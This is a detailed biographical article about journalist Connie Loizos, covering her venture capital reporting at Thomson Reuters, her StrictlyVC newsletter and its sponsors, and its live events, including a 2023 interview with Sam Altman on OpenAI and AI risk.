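# Connie Loizos: venture capital reporter, founder of StrictlyVC and editor of TechCrunch

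## Reporting on venture capital before StrictlyVC, 1996 to 2013

Connie Loizos is an American journalist who has written since 1996 about venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in exchange for a share of ownership. She founded the daily newsletter StrictlyVC in 2013 and became editor-in-chief and general manager of the technology news site TechCrunch in 2023. Before starting the newsletter, she worked for other publications. From 2007 she worked at Thomson Reuters, where many of her readers raised or supplied venture money.

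### How venture firms raise money, and how reporters find out

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. Garfinkle (2024), in *What GPs and LPs say to each other behind closed doors*, describes the business as "one link in a chain", in which the firm gives money to founders and asks for it from limited partners, the outside investors in its funds. Many of these are pension funds, university endowments and foundations. Each commits a sum to a particular fund, and the firm "closes" the fund once it has enough commitments. Sometimes it does this in stages, so that it can start investing after a first close while it looks for the rest. The firm collects the cash later, in parts, as it finds companies to back, and usually keeps a reserve for those that need more. The investor Manu Kumar's first fund, which Loizos covered in 2010, is a small example. It had $6.25 million to invest over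 three to four years, in amounts of $100,000 to $250,000 per company, with some capital set aside for later rounds.

Limited partners get their money back at an exit, when another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. They then put some of the proceeds into new funds, so fundraising tends to fall after a few bad years for exits. Carta's *In a slow fundraising environment, investors spy an opportunity for emerging managers* gives this as the main cause of the 2025 fundraising slump, and it applied equally in 2009.

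Startups and venture funds generally publish no accounts, and until 2013 US securities rules usually barred a firm from advertising a private fund while raising it. When the San Jose Mercury News counted 11 blogs by venture capitalists, Holtz, in *Blogs open up the secret world of venture capital*, considered them newsworthy in "a profession known for its secrecy". Reporters therefore rely on people who will talk, notices that firms file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whatever public pension funds disclose about their holdings, and counts compiled by data companies.

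A story from the summer of 2008 drew on most of these. Loizos reported on peHUB, a Thomson Reuters news site about private equity (investment in companies not traded on a stock exchange, including venture capital), that DAG Ventures was raising its fourth fund. The post, marked "Updated", gives the fund's size as both $800 million and $600 million. It attributes the lower figure to several sources, one of whom said the firm had first aimed for $700 million. A longer, unsigned version, Buyouts' *DAG Ventures back to market seeking $600M*, opens with the same line and explains that the sum was surprising because DAG's first venture fund, four years earlier, had closed at $60.3 million. The firm had grown by joining later rounds in companies that Kleiner Perkins and other sought-after firms had already backed. An unnamed endowment manager doubted that this made sense for such a large fund, since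 DAG was paying marked-up prices. Disclosures from CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, showed that DAG had collected only about a quarter of its previous fund from investors by the end of 2007.

Primack (2011), in *DAG Ventures raising $500 million*, put the money DAG raised in 2008 at about $500 million, some $300 million less than the target reported earlier. The sources may still have been right about the target, since funds can miss their targets and the financial crisis hit that autumn.

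### The jobs

Loizos writes in *About Connie*, her biography on the StrictlyVC site, that she began covering venture capital and startups at the original Red Herring, a technology business magazine she joined in 1996. She held staff positions at Dow Jones, Time Inc. and Crain Communications before covering venture capital for the San Jose Mercury News, Silicon Valley's daily newspaper. In 2007 she joined Thomson Reuters, where she was a senior editor and, by her own account, wrote thousands of news stories, columns and profiles for several of the company's titles.

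The jobs in the middle of that list are undated. Yahoo's *Connie Loizos Appointed General Manager and Editor-in-Chief of TechCrunch*, a 2023 press release, names the same employers and is no more exact about the dates. Neither biography gives Loizos's job title at Dow Jones, Time Inc. or Crain, or identifies which of their many publications she worked on. Her years at the Mercury News are a little easier to place, because in September 2008 she recalled writing for the paper "a couple of years ago" about venture capitalists who had become founders.

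The sources also disagree on small details. The biography at the Milken Institute, a think tank that has had her on a panel, dates her time at Red Herring to "the late '90s". It also shortens Thomson Reuters to Reuters, which suggests a general news agency, though much of her work there was for trade publications. Thomson bought Reuters only in 2008, so the job she dates to 2007 presumably began at Thomson. Yahoo dates the start of her career to 1996, but Loizos says only that she began covering venture capital then.

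She also freelanced for Barron's, Fast Company, Inc. and Portfolio, a business magazine that Condé Nast has since closed. At least some of her Portfolio work was about Halsey Minor, the co-founder of the technology site CNet, whom she also covered repeatedly on peHUB. Her biography mentions "a couple of books" without giving their titles.

### The work at Thomson Reuters

Many of the peHUB posts are now on the website of Venture Capital Journal, a trade magazine that Thomson Reuters published alongside peHUB. Some are a line or two about another reporter's story, some are full interviews, and a few have nothing to do with finance.

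Her profile of Neil Patel ran in the magazine in February 2008, when he was a 22-year-old blogger and entrepreneur who had not yet graduated from Cal State Fullerton. Reintroducing the piece on the site in 2010, Loizos admitted to "becoming immediately smitten with him and his story". Profiles depend on access, and founders who grant it usually have something to promote, so her admission at least lets readers take her enthusiasm into account. She could also be skeptical. When Brightroll called itself the world's largest branded video advertising network, she wrote that this might be "the truth or hyperbole" before praising its co-founder's knowledge of the trade.

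She could be more direct with investors. In early 2009 Bloomberg reported that Redpoint Ventures, an early backer of MySpace, was telling its startups to cut their staffs by 10 percent, and cited the firm's Geoff Yang. Loizos emailed Yang that night to ask why the advice came so late and whether a blanket cut might damage some of Redpoint's companies. Yang answered almost at once. Other firms had given their warnings months before; eWeek relayed an account of an October 2008 Sequoia Capital meeting that began with a picture of a gravestone and the words "R.I.P.: Good Times". The second question was harder, because Redpoint had reportedly given the advice in front of its limited partners, whose money was at stake if it was wrong. Around the same time the recruiter Nancy Albertini told Loizos that investors had in some cases pressed for cuts that were too deep.

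After a panel called "20 Tough Questions for VCs" at TechCrunch's conference in September 2008, Loizos complained that the questions were rehashed from other panels. A public relations executive asked what she would have asked instead. She posted a list of questions, and to her surprise, an investor named Carl Showalter sent answers.

The investors Loizos wrote about often would not discuss fundraising, the subject her readers most wanted to know about, so she also used SEC filings. Early in 2010 she had lunch with Stewart Alsop, a former journalist who had started the venture firm Alsop Louie Partners with Gilman Louie. Alsop talked freely about the venture business, which he called "completely subjective", but refused to talk about fundraising. Loizos pointed her readers to the firm's Form D, the notice a company files with the SEC when it sells securities privately, and reported a first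 close of $20.25 million on its second fund. The form gave no target, so she guessed about $75 million, the size of the first fund, and told readers it was a guess. A filing for another firm, Longworth Venture Partners, did suggest a target, of up to $180 million. Loizos thought this was within reach because Longworth's previous fund had closed with $120 million.

### The fundraising figures for 2009

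On January 11, 2010, Thomson Reuters and the National Venture Capital Association released their count of the funds US venture firms had raised in 2009. Loizos called 2009 the "lousiest year" since 1993 by number of funds, or since 2003 by dollars. Only 26 first-time funds and 93 follow-on funds had closed. In this count, a first-time fund is the first raised by a new firm, even if its partners have invested before, and a follow-on fund is any later one. According to VatorNews (2010), the funds raised $15.2 billion in total, 47 percent less than the year before.

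She told readers that 26 was about a third of the number of first-time funds in each of the previous four years, and that 93 was roughly half the usual number of follow-on funds. The earlier counts are in Thomson Reuters' *Venture Capital Fundraising Activity Registers Second Consecutive Quarterly Decline* (2009), from three months before:

| Year | First-time funds | 2009's 26 as a share of these | Follow-on funds | 2009's 93 as a share of these |
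|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 68 | 38% | 174 | 53% |
| 2006 | 57 | 46% | 185 | 50% |
| 2007 | 62 | 42% | 189 | 49% |
| 2008 | 51 | 51% | 173 | 54% |

The figure of a half is right, but a third is too low. In 2008, 51 new firms raised funds, and 26 is about half of that. On these numbers, the drop for newcomers was only a little worse than the drop for everyone else.

The January count was provisional. By April, the 2009 count had risen to 28 first-time and 112 follow-on funds, according to Fierce Biotech's *Quarter Shows Decline in Number of Funds and Dollars Raised* (2010). That was a little under half the average of the four earlier years for new firms and about three fifths for established ones. Loizos was right that new firms fared worse, though the gap was smaller than her post implied.

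Her employer produced the data with the lobby of the industry she covered, though nothing in the post suggests that this softened her tone. Los Angeles Times' *A tough year for U.S. venture capital fundraising* (2010) reported a rival count from Dow Jones, which found that firms raised $13 billion in 2009. The two counts differed by more than $2 billion, but both showed that the total had roughly halved.

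Loizos offered the numbers as some consolation to partners who had tried and failed to raise money in 2009 ("join the club"). The numbers were also a warning of more competition in 2010. Mark Heesen, the NVCA's president, said that many firms had stayed out of the market in 2009 and could not keep waiting, so they would be raising funds in 2010 alongside those already due to do so. New firms were in the weakest position. In the first three months of 2009, three first-time funds closed, compared with 37 follow-on funds, and firms with solid track records could still get sizable commitments, according to Thomson Reuters' *Venture Capital Fundraising Activity Slows Considerably in the First Quarter of 2009* (2009).

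Limited partners could interpret the same figures as giving them more bargaining power, with more firms competing for each commitment, but they also had less money to commit. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology-based economic development, reported 86 stock-market listings of venture-backed companies in 2007, 6 in 2008 and 13 in 2009.

### Opinions about the industry

People debated that winter whether 2009 was a temporary downturn for venture capital or the start of a smaller industry. In the March/April 2010 issue of Technology Review, the New Yorker columnist James Surowiecki argued that the trouble was structural. According to MIT Technology Review, funds from 1996 and 1997 had returned 80 to 100 percent on average, while those from 1999 and 2000 had lost money.

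Loizos found the argument persuasive and much of the article familiar. She called the industry "still-overfunded" even after a year in which fundraising had fallen by nearly half, evidently because she thought there had been far too much money to begin with. She noted that firms of every size would accept the diagnosis and then blame each other. The big ones thought there should be far fewer firms, all like themselves, and the small ones thought the big ones were bloated now that startups cost so little to run. She credited Surowiecki with adding a reason for people outside the industry to care how much money was in it.

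In 2012 Loizos returned to the oversupply of money in venture capital, focusing on the limited partners who supplied it. At a Venture Capital Journal conference, Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, told limited partners to stop pouring money into the firms with the best past results, because their commitments would change those funds' results. Loizos reported that he also worried they had not learned to be wary of funds above $1 billion. The Kauffman Foundation, itself a limited partner, had criticized such investors more harshly that spring. According to Harvard Business Review's *Is Venture Capital Broken?* (2012), the foundation found that they put too much into underperforming funds, and that most of the funds it had backed failed to beat the public stock market.

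When Malcolm Gladwell argued in the New Yorker that successful entrepreneurs are cautious predators rather than risk-takers, Loizos called him "a brilliant storyteller" and "a purveyor of garbage". She objected that a founder who limits the downside is still taking a risk, and that people can be both bold and careful.

By May 2013, much of what Loizos published on peHUB was daily round-ups of links, each with a few lines of commentary and the sign-off "And so much more!" She also published reported items, such as one on the entrepreneur Jason Calacanis raising a $10 million fund. The round-ups were already close to a daily newsletter, and late that year she started her own.

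## Starting and running the StrictlyVC newsletter

The oldest issue in StrictlyVC's online archive is dated September 16, 2013, the day before Loizos posted one of its first columns, *Stewart Alsop on His Firm's "Kid VCs"*. Her biography says she founded the newsletter in "late 2013", though mid-September is a little early for that description. The September 16 issue has no greeting or launch announcement, so she may have sent earlier issues to a few people. But it was probably among the first, because eight days later she was thanking readers for signing up and asking them to tell their friends.

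Loizos gives no reason in the biography for leaving Thomson Reuters. The closest explanation is StrictlyVC's *Mission* page, which argues for a free daily email devoted only to venture investing. The page criticizes a "tech news echo chamber" in which outlets keep posting the same, often small, story. StrictlyVC would cover people and companies likely to matter six months later, such as a startup about to raise money or a team planning a new fund.

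Other technology journalists were leaving large employers at the time. On September 20, Loizos noted that Walt Mossberg and Kara Swisher, whose site AllThingsD was splitting from Dow Jones, were reportedly seeking investors for a venture valued at $30 million to $40 million. StrictlyVC was much smaller, and Loizos was still its sole proprietor ten years later.

### One morning's issue

On September 24, 2013, Loizos posted StrictlyVC's *Don Dodge on Indoor Marketing*, an interview with a Google Ventures adviser, and sent out an issue that shows how the newsletter worked. It began with a greeting and her email address, for anyone who wanted to talk, complain or send "a hot tip". Two general news items followed, one on Beijing lifting its ban on Twitter and Facebook inside the Shanghai free-trade zone, and the other on Twitter reportedly choosing the New York Stock Exchange for a listing that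 would value it at about $16 billion. The next item was an original column on whether venture firms should advertise.

The lists came after the column. "New Fundings" had eight entries, from 700,000 euros for a Spanish app company to $67 million of debt for a skin-care company. A typical entry gave the company's location and business, the sum, the investors, and often what it had raised before. An investor could use the list to see which competitors of their portfolio companies had new cash, who was backing a particular kind of business, and which startups might need another round in a year or so.

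The section on stock-market listings gave the expected price range for Foundation Medicine, a cancer genomics company due to start trading the next day, and named its venture backers, which would soon have shares they could sell. Hires, acquisitions and fund news had their own lists, and the issue included a job listing at Silicon Valley Bank for junior readers. It ended with links for leisure reading and shopping, including a supply kit for Armageddon. At the bottom, Loizos asked for advertisers and for story suggestions, "anonymous or otherwise".

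She took much of this from other people's reporting, which she credited, and much from SEC filings, as she had at peHUB. On September 23 she reported that Iconiq Capital, a firm investing for wealthy families, had raised a $10 million fund whose name ended in "BL". She presumed the money was for BlackLine Systems, an accounting software company that Iconiq had backed the month before.

Some of the short items were her own work. In the September 16 issue she reported that Bain Capital Ventures had parted with four associates, three of whom might be "up for grabs". She also reported that Hidden Reflex, a seven-person company with a privacy-focused web browser, was looking for about $1 million, and quoted its chief executive on why people would want the product. The item gave readers the advance notice promised on the Mission page, and it also gave the company free publicity among investors.

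### The early columns

The first columns were mostly about how venture investors work. In the September 16 issue, Tony Conrad, chief executive of the startup About.me and a partner at True Ventures, argued that it is easier to go from investing to founding a company than the other way round. He thought founders who invest on the side tend to be too generous. True typically wanted 20 percent of a company for $1.25 million, while these founders often asked for a much smaller stake for a similar check.

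Two days later, the subject was Stewart Alsop, who had refused to discuss fundraising with Loizos in 2010. He told her that people in their thirties and forties should work at companies before becoming investors. Loizos found this "somewhat ironic", since his firm recruited college sophomores to look for startups on campus. She asked whether it was fair to give students a taste of a career most could not have, in a shrinking industry. Alsop conceded that some hoped to become venture capitalists straight out of college, but said the firm "beats it out of them".

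Loizos's September 24 column on advertising came the day after the ban on advertising private funds ended. The investors she asked about advertising often laughed. She replied that investors had also laughed at practices they later accepted. Selling a stake early to another investor had looked like an admission of defeat in 2004 but was now considered smart. Leading firms had once avoided reporters and now employed people to court them. The argument is a bit too easy, because she used only examples that had caught on, and ideas that investors mocked and then forgot would not come to mind. But she was right that embarrassment was a poor reason to rule out advertising.

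She expected skeptical investors to object, but they asked her how they could advertise without breaking the rules. She phoned Jay Gould, a lawyer who advised investment funds, and published his answers three days later in a second, more useful column. Under amendments that Gould expected the SEC to adopt largely as proposed, a firm would have to file a notice at least 15 days before it started advertising, describe its methods and submit its offering documents. If one of its investments went bad during the campaign, it would have to correct its performance claims promptly. In return, it could publish its results on its website and discuss the fund on television. Gould said that "a couple" of clients planned to try it.

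Loizos asked for more disclosure from AngelList, a site where individuals invest in startups together. AngelList had just introduced Syndicates, which let an angel (someone who invests personal money in startups) bring other investors into a deal. The angel would take 15 percent of any profit and AngelList 5 percent, leaving 80 percent for the other investors.

In StrictlyVC's *The Case for More Transparency on AngelList*, she argued that the site should publish the records of the people leading its Syndicates. The author Tim Ferriss had raised $350,000 for a logistics startup called Shyp in 53 minutes, and she found it hard not to be skeptical of such a quick investment. Venture firms, by contrast, had to be vetted, spend months meeting pension funds and wealthy families, and put in their own money, typically 3 percent. This process left "a trail of evidence" about how hard they would work.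 She credited the gossip site Valleywag with the point that Syndicates could turn into a popularity contest without figures on returns, and she proposed an objective rating system.

Loizos makes a strong case for publishing returns, but her comparison with venture firms is weaker support for it. Hard work at fundraising is weak evidence of good results, and vetting had not kept limited partners out of the weak funds that the Kauffman Foundation complained about. She wanted "some public accounting" from AngelList, which is more than most venture firms offered, since they show their records to prospective investors in private.

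In StrictlyVC's October 28, 2013 issue, Loizos wrote about Homebrew, a new seed fund, which makes small first investments in startups. Such companies can fail if larger investors decline to fund their next stage, and Loizos asked whether Homebrew's might "fall off a cliff". She reported that Homebrew co-founder Hunter Walk had raised money from four institutional investors partly so that he could go back to them if his companies needed more. Homebrew's six startups also charged subscription or transaction fees, and Walk thought this revenue might help them attract later investors, though Loizos noted that it was no guarantee.

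### Sponsors and subscribers

The StrictlyVC newsletter was free to read. When Yahoo bought StrictlyVC in August 2023, Axios' *TechCrunch acquires StrictlyVC, appoints Connie Loizos to lead* reported that it had 60,000 subscribers and was profitable, with revenue from sponsorship of the newsletter, podcast and events. Loizos had been running it alongside her job at TechCrunch since 2015, and They Got Acquired, a site about the sale of small businesses, calls it a "side hustle". No revenue figure is public, and StrictlyVC could have been profitable on little revenue, because a newsletter with one proprietor has few large costs apart from that person's time.

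Sponsors were paying to reach the venture capitalists, entrepreneurs, fund managers, lawyers, investment bankers and accountants whom StrictlyVC's *Advertising* page lists among its subscribers. For a bank or law firm that wants startups as clients, 60,000 such readers may be worth more than a much larger general audience. The page also advertises an open rate of more than 2.5 times "industry averages", but gives neither the rate nor the average.

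Venture firms posed a difficulty because they were the newsletter's subject, its main sources and also some of its backers. Their backing may have begun in the first week. The issues of September 16 to 19 had an image between the column and the list of fundings, labeled with the news that SigmaWest, a venture firm, had moved to San Francisco. Loizos put an ordinary illustration in that spot on other days, so the label does not prove that SigmaWest paid, but it was unrelated to the columns above it and reads like an advertisement.

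By 2018, Loizos was explicitly acknowledging support from venture firms. In the May 14 issue of StrictlyVC, she thanked Lightspeed Venture Partners for its "very generous support" of an evening of drinks, and Norwest Venture Partners for offering its offices for an event. The July 17 issue listed Norwest as a partner in that event, along with KCPR, a public relations firm for venture capital and startup clients. KCPR's business was to get its clients noticed by reporters, and Loizos was one of the most relevant. She named these backers at the top of the newsletter, so readers at least knew who they were.

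None of these issues shows a sponsor changing a story, but readers could not have known if Loizos ever dropped an item to avoid offending a sponsor. What she did publish offers some evidence of independence. She criticized AngelList just after it had raised $24 million from investors including Google Ventures and Kleiner Perkins.

She was harder on Kleiner itself. Ellen Pao, a former partner, had sued the firm for gender discrimination. In the first week of the archive, Loizos wrote that Pao's new job at Reddit could help her case by showing that she had looked for work and that another employer wanted her. The column relied on unnamed legal experts and gave Kleiner's side only through its public statements. Loizos ended the newsletter version by calling the case "a nightmare that just will not end" for Kleiner, a line missing from the version on the site.

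The need for access to sources probably put more pressure on Loizos's reporting than sponsorship did. Several early columns relied on one interview with someone who stood to gain. On September 30, 2013, Loizos asked whether American venture firms should return to China. Her main source was David Chao, a co-founder of DCM, which had invested there since 1999 and had just sold a company to Alibaba. Chao said plenty of firms could still establish themselves there. He knew the market well, but he also had an interest in sounding optimistic about it. Loizos gave DCM's record in the column, so readers could see that interest, but she quoted no one who had lost money in China and left.

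The Mission page does not mention sponsors or conflicts of interest, but the site has a separate Code of Ethics page. As sole proprietor in 2013, Loizos did both the reporting and the advertising sales, so a written code could not give her the separation that larger publications try to keep between those jobs. Advertising inquiries now go to a TechCrunch address.

### Working alone, and with Alex Gove

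Producing a column and a dozen lists every weekday left little time for checking. In the issue of September 19, 2013, Loizos valued 20 million Groupon shares at "roughly $225", omitting the word "million". Five days later she described $6 million raised by a syringe company as part of a $3 million round. The errors were small, but readers might use such figures in their work, and an editor would probably have caught them. Loizos was open about the newsletter's limits. On September 27 she asked readers to excuse any typos because "StrictlyVC" was "a little tired" after a birthday celebration, sometimes writing as though she and the newsletter were the same person. On October 15 Loizos (2013) apologized for a shorter issue after a public holiday.

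When Loizos took a break in the summer of 2015, the investor and writer Semil Shah wrote the columns. His issue of August 5, 2015 included an interview with Jeff Lee of DCM, the firm that had supplied her main source on China. The newsletter identified Shah as an investor, but having one cover his own industry created a potential conflict of interest, because he may later want to join a deal with the people he interviews or may be competing with them for one.

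Loizos now produces the newsletter with Alex Gove, a former journalist who has also been a venture capitalist and a company executive. Every issue on its current site from December 19, 2025, to February 6, 2026, has a joint byline. The description of their podcast, *StrictlyVC Download*, as of June 2026, states that Gove "today runs StrictlyVC" and identifies Loizos as editor-in-chief of TechCrunch. This suggests that Gove does most of the daily work, though the byline doesn't show who writes which part.

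The newsletter is still free and comes out on weekdays, except holidays. The summaries usually pair two pieces of business news with something frivolous, such as caviar kits for McNuggets or a parrot driving a Waymo, much as the 2013 issues ended with shopping links. The main stories are now mostly about very large companies. Of the 25 headlines from that winter, nine concern Elon Musk or his companies, and several others are about the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these companies still fit the newsletter's original subject, because they are private and raise money from venture investors. But other technology publications were also covering them that winter, and Loizos had started StrictlyVC partly to get away from stories that everyone else was running.

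## StrictlyVC's live interviews and podcast

StrictlyVC also ran evening events where people in the venture business paid to meet over drinks and watch Loizos and other journalists interview investors and founders. She and Gove later released some of the interviews on their podcast. The best known is her January 2023 conversation with Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, who said the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us".

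### How an evening worked

StrictlyVC charged $105 a person for an event on November 13, 2019, at the San Francisco office of NextWorld Capital, a venture firm with its own art gallery (StrictlyVC, 2019). Guests arrived at 5:00 for drinks. At 5:50 Loizos gave the opening remarks with her co-host, Craig Hanson of NextWorld. Five 25-minute conversations followed, and then more drinks. The interviews took about two hours of an evening that lasted more than three, and many guests probably valued the time to socialize as much as the interviews.

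The speakers included Cyan Banister, an early investor in SpaceX and Uber, and Michael Grimes, who ran technology banking at Morgan Stanley. Journalists from other publications also took part. Sheera Frenkel of the New York Times, who had contributed to an investigation of Facebook's leaders the year before, appeared with Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The sponsors included a public relations firm and a company selling software for tracking share ownership, both of which could expect to find clients among the attendees.

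The series' start date is unclear. Loizos was holding events by 2018, when Norwest offered its offices for one. The web address for an evening in March 2020 contains the number 14, which may be its place in the series. If so, and if she held three or four a year, the first was around 2016.

StrictlyVC moved its March 2020 evening event online because of the pandemic and offered refunds (StrictlyVC, 2020). The speakers were Laura Deming, who invests in aging research; the head of the sneaker marketplace StockX; and several venture capitalists, including Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian.

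### StrictlyVC Download

StrictlyVC released the first episode of its podcast, *Connie & Alex*, on February 7, 2020. In it, Loizos and Gove discussed the week's technology news, and then Gove interviewed Loizos. The podcast had outside guests from the second episode on, and by March most of the conversations were about the pandemic. One guest, Chris Douvos of Ahoy Capital, explained how limited partners saw the market.

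The podcast's description now mentions only an interview, not the news discussion. The guests have become more varied. In 2026 they included Theo Baker, a student journalist whose reporting led Stanford's president to resign, and Max Tegmark, an AI researcher who wants binding safety standards for AI companies. Loizos and Gove also questioned Jamie Siminoff, founder of the doorbell camera company Ring, about a feature for finding lost dogs that critics saw as a step toward neighborhood surveillance.

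Some episodes are recordings of stage interviews. A September 2023 episode combines two of Loizos's interviews from TechCrunch's Disrupt conference, one with Reed Jobs, who had started a fund for cancer treatments, and one with Katie Haun, a former prosecutor investing in cryptocurrency. Reusing the recordings saves work and lets people hear the interviews without buying a ticket. But guests may be more guarded, or perform more, in front of their peers and possible backers than they would in a studio.

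### Sam Altman on January 12, 2023

Altman came to StrictlyVC's San Francisco event six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and stayed for an hour. StrictlyVC published the interview as two videos. The first was about Altman's personal investments, according to StrictlyVC's summary, which Lifeboat Foundation's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part one* reproduces. Altman said Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company, was the one thing besides OpenAI that took up a lot of his time. He and Loizos also discussed Twitter, supersonic jets, making babies out of skin cells, and cryptocurrency, in which he said he was "not super interested".

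The second half was about AI. Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) is a machine transcript without speaker labels, though it is usually clear who is talking. Loizos began by asking why ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had surprised people so much. Altman was puzzled by the reaction to ChatGPT, because the underlying model had been available to other companies for about ten months and he had expected one of them to build something similar.

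She then asked what had given him the confidence to release these systems, and whether there were enough guardrails. "It seems like it," he said. He said OpenAI tried to break its own models, brought in outside testers and auditors, and thought it safer to release weak systems gradually than to surprise everyone with a powerful one. Loizos didn't ask what the testers had found or whether they could stop a release. She went on to ask when OpenAI would release GPT-4, its next model, but Altman wouldn't say. He said people hoping for a machine with general intelligence were "begging to be disappointed".

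Loizos next asked about 2019, when she had interviewed Altman on stage shortly before OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft. According to StrictlyVC's description, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman in conversation with StrictlyVC* (2023), that conversation covered OpenAI's mission and some of the criticism it faced. Altman had admitted that OpenAI had no revenue and no idea how to get any. It had made "a soft promise to investors" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman agreed that it sounded like an episode of the TV comedy *Silicon Valley*. Levine's Bloomberg column *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (2025) quoted the answer at length and called the interview "famous".

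In 2023 Loizos read part of Altman's 2019 answer back to him. She had already told him that she and others had thought he was being "hyperbolic" in 2019, when he was "dead serious". Altman replied that "in some sense that's what's happening". He said OpenAI had built a system it couldn't work out how to make money from, and outsiders had found uses for it once they could try it. This was a generous reading of his promise, which was that the AI would come up with the business plan. By his account, customers had done it instead. He conceded that it was "not quite" the same. Loizos did not press him on the difference and asked about OpenAI's revenue from licensing its models, which he said was "not much".

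She was more persistent about competition. When she asked whether rivals might turn AI into a cheap commodity, Altman said he partly hoped so, because he wanted several advanced systems offering different viewpoints. Loizos pointed out that this was not great for business, and asked how the systems could have different viewpoints if they all learned from the same data. In one of his fullest answers, Altman said he wanted society to set broad limits on what AI could do, and each user to write a few pages about their own values for the system to follow.

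Altman refused to say whether Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into Bing and Office. He called Loizos "a very experienced and professional reporter" who knew he couldn't comment, and asked why she had tried. She said she'd thought he might answer. She then asked whether the agreement with Microsoft stopped OpenAI from building its own products, and he said it didn't.

Loizos then asked about Google, which had told its staff that its chatbot was not ready for release. She suggested that OpenAI might have "rushed out" ChatGPT because Google had something just as good. Altman replied that he hadn't seen Google's system but assumed it was good. He didn't address the suggestion of rushing, though it conflicted with what he had said earlier about releasing things carefully, and Loizos moved on to schools.

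Altman compared ChatGPT to the calculator, which had changed what schools tested in math classes. When Loizos asked about watermarks that would identify AI-written text, he said OpenAI would experiment with them but warned schools not to rely on them. She followed up by asking whether such tools might be irrelevant within months, and he suspected they would be. Her last questions before opening the floor were about Anthropic (a rival founded by former OpenAI staff), a shared code of principles for AI companies, and when AI would generate video.

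The room was small enough for Loizos to run over to the first questioner herself, who asked about fusion power. The second audience question was about the best and worst cases for AI. Altman said the best case was so good that "you sound like a really crazy person" describing it. The bad case was "lights out for all of us", but in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse of a very powerful system. He called for much more work on safety, and argued that making AI safer and making it more capable were "almost the same thing". Nobody asked how AI might cause the bad case, or why he expected more capable systems to be safer.

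The questions that followed ranged from the state of San Francisco to remote work, and one person who had heard Altman's earlier talk admitted they had been "highly skeptical" of it. Near the end someone, apparently Loizos, asked whether anyone should drop what they were doing because "they're cooked", and Altman couldn't think of anyone.

### How the press used the interview

Lifeboat Foundation's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)* (2023), a repost dated January 18, includes StrictlyVC's own summary of the AI half of the interview. The summary lists the best and worst cases for AI last, after regulation, competition and Google, while other publications put them first.

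Jackson (2023), in *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot says the worst-case scenario...*, wrote for Business Insider on January 25 that Altman "was asked" about the two cases during an interview with Loizos, so most readers would have assumed that she asked. In *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, written for Fortune a day later, Bove (2023) credited only "a VC event in San Francisco on Jan. 12". Bove took Altman's quotation from a colleague's reporting. It reads "I think the worst case is lights-out for all of us", which has the same meaning as the transcript but different words.

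Fortune did credit StrictlyVC that June in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed about what he unleashed* (Shin, 2023), which put the remark first in a list of 15 quotations. The headline referred to a "descent into sleepless panic", which doesn't fit the January interview, where Altman made the remark after spending most of his answer on how good things could get. PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'* also credited StrictlyVC, by way of Yahoo Finance, but its headline combined two worries that Altman had listed separately.

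Jackson, Bove and Shin all left out that Altman was answering a question from the audience when he said the line that made the interview famous. They also left out his claim that safety and capability were nearly the same thing, which was arguably more useful to know about the head of an AI company. Loizos still deserves credit for getting Altman on stage and giving the audience time with him.

StrictlyVC reused the interview as a podcast episode. Loizos and Gove began *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on ChatGPT and Our Future with AI* with Gove's thoughts about where AI was heading.

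### Access, hosts and friendly audiences

These events are valuable mainly because they get people to talk. Altman came twice, and the first time he said something about OpenAI's finances that most chief executives would have kept private. Because StrictlyVC recorded it, Loizos could hold him to it more than three years later. Audience members could also ask questions that she hadn't thought of or had chosen not to ask.

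But speakers apparently give their time for free, and an interviewer who wants them back has a reason to be pleasant. In its descriptions of the Altman interviews, StrictlyVC thanks him for being "generous with his time" and recalls that "we had fun". Pressing someone is also harder in front of a paying audience than by email, which is how Loizos asked Geoff Yang blunt questions about layoffs in 2009. She pressed Altman on business and competitors, but she mostly accepted his first answer on safety, where he himself said the stakes were highest.

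Some hosts and sponsors have also been speakers, which is a separate problem. Felicis Ventures was the "exclusive partner" of the March 2020 evening, and its founder, Aydin Senkut, was on the first panel, about the joy and agony of launching a venture fund. Phoenix Court's *StrictlyVC Event* (2024) describes a sold-out event in London on May 21, 2024, moderated by Loizos and two TechCrunch colleagues. One speaker was Saul Klein, who invests in Europe and co-founded LocalGlobe, part of the Phoenix Court group of venture funds. He and the investor Raluca Ragab discussed investing in Europe.

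Both bookings were defensible. Senkut had started a venture firm and Klein had invested in Europe for years, so Loizos might well have invited them anyway. StrictlyVC also named Felicis as its partner on the program. But the audience couldn't tell whether a speaker had been chosen on merit or because of the sponsorship or the venue, and an interviewer is unlikely to embarrass the host. This probably matters little when the subject is the venture market in general. It would matter more if the subject were the host's own fund or its companies, and a speaker who hadn't helped pay for the event would be a better choice for those topics.

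On balance, the evenings seem better at getting people to say interesting things than at testing whether those things are true, so the recordings are valuable to other reporters, who can check the claims afterward.

### The events since 2024

Yahoo planned to expand the events when it bought StrictlyVC in 2023, and they have since spread beyond San Francisco. StrictlyVC went to London and then, in late 2024, held an evening in New York, where Loizos and Gove recorded an episode with Marc Lore, founder of the food company Wonder, who discussed its purchase of the delivery service Grubhub. The first Athens event followed in 2025.

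At the 2026 event in San Francisco, Loizos interviewed Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, whose software lets people build programs with AI. They discussed Replit's competition with the large AI companies and its dispute with Apple over app store rules. Marina Temkin, a TechCrunch reporter, interviewed Lior Susan of Eclipse Ventures, which had just raised $1.3 billion to invest in robotics, manufacturing and other physical uses of AI. The podcast versions last 19 and 21 minutes, so the interviews were about as short as those in 2019.

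Susan's appearance shows how much easier it has become to get fundraising news since 2010, when Stewart Alsop refused to discuss it. Susan had finished raising the money, which makes it easier to talk, and also had something to gain from the publicity.

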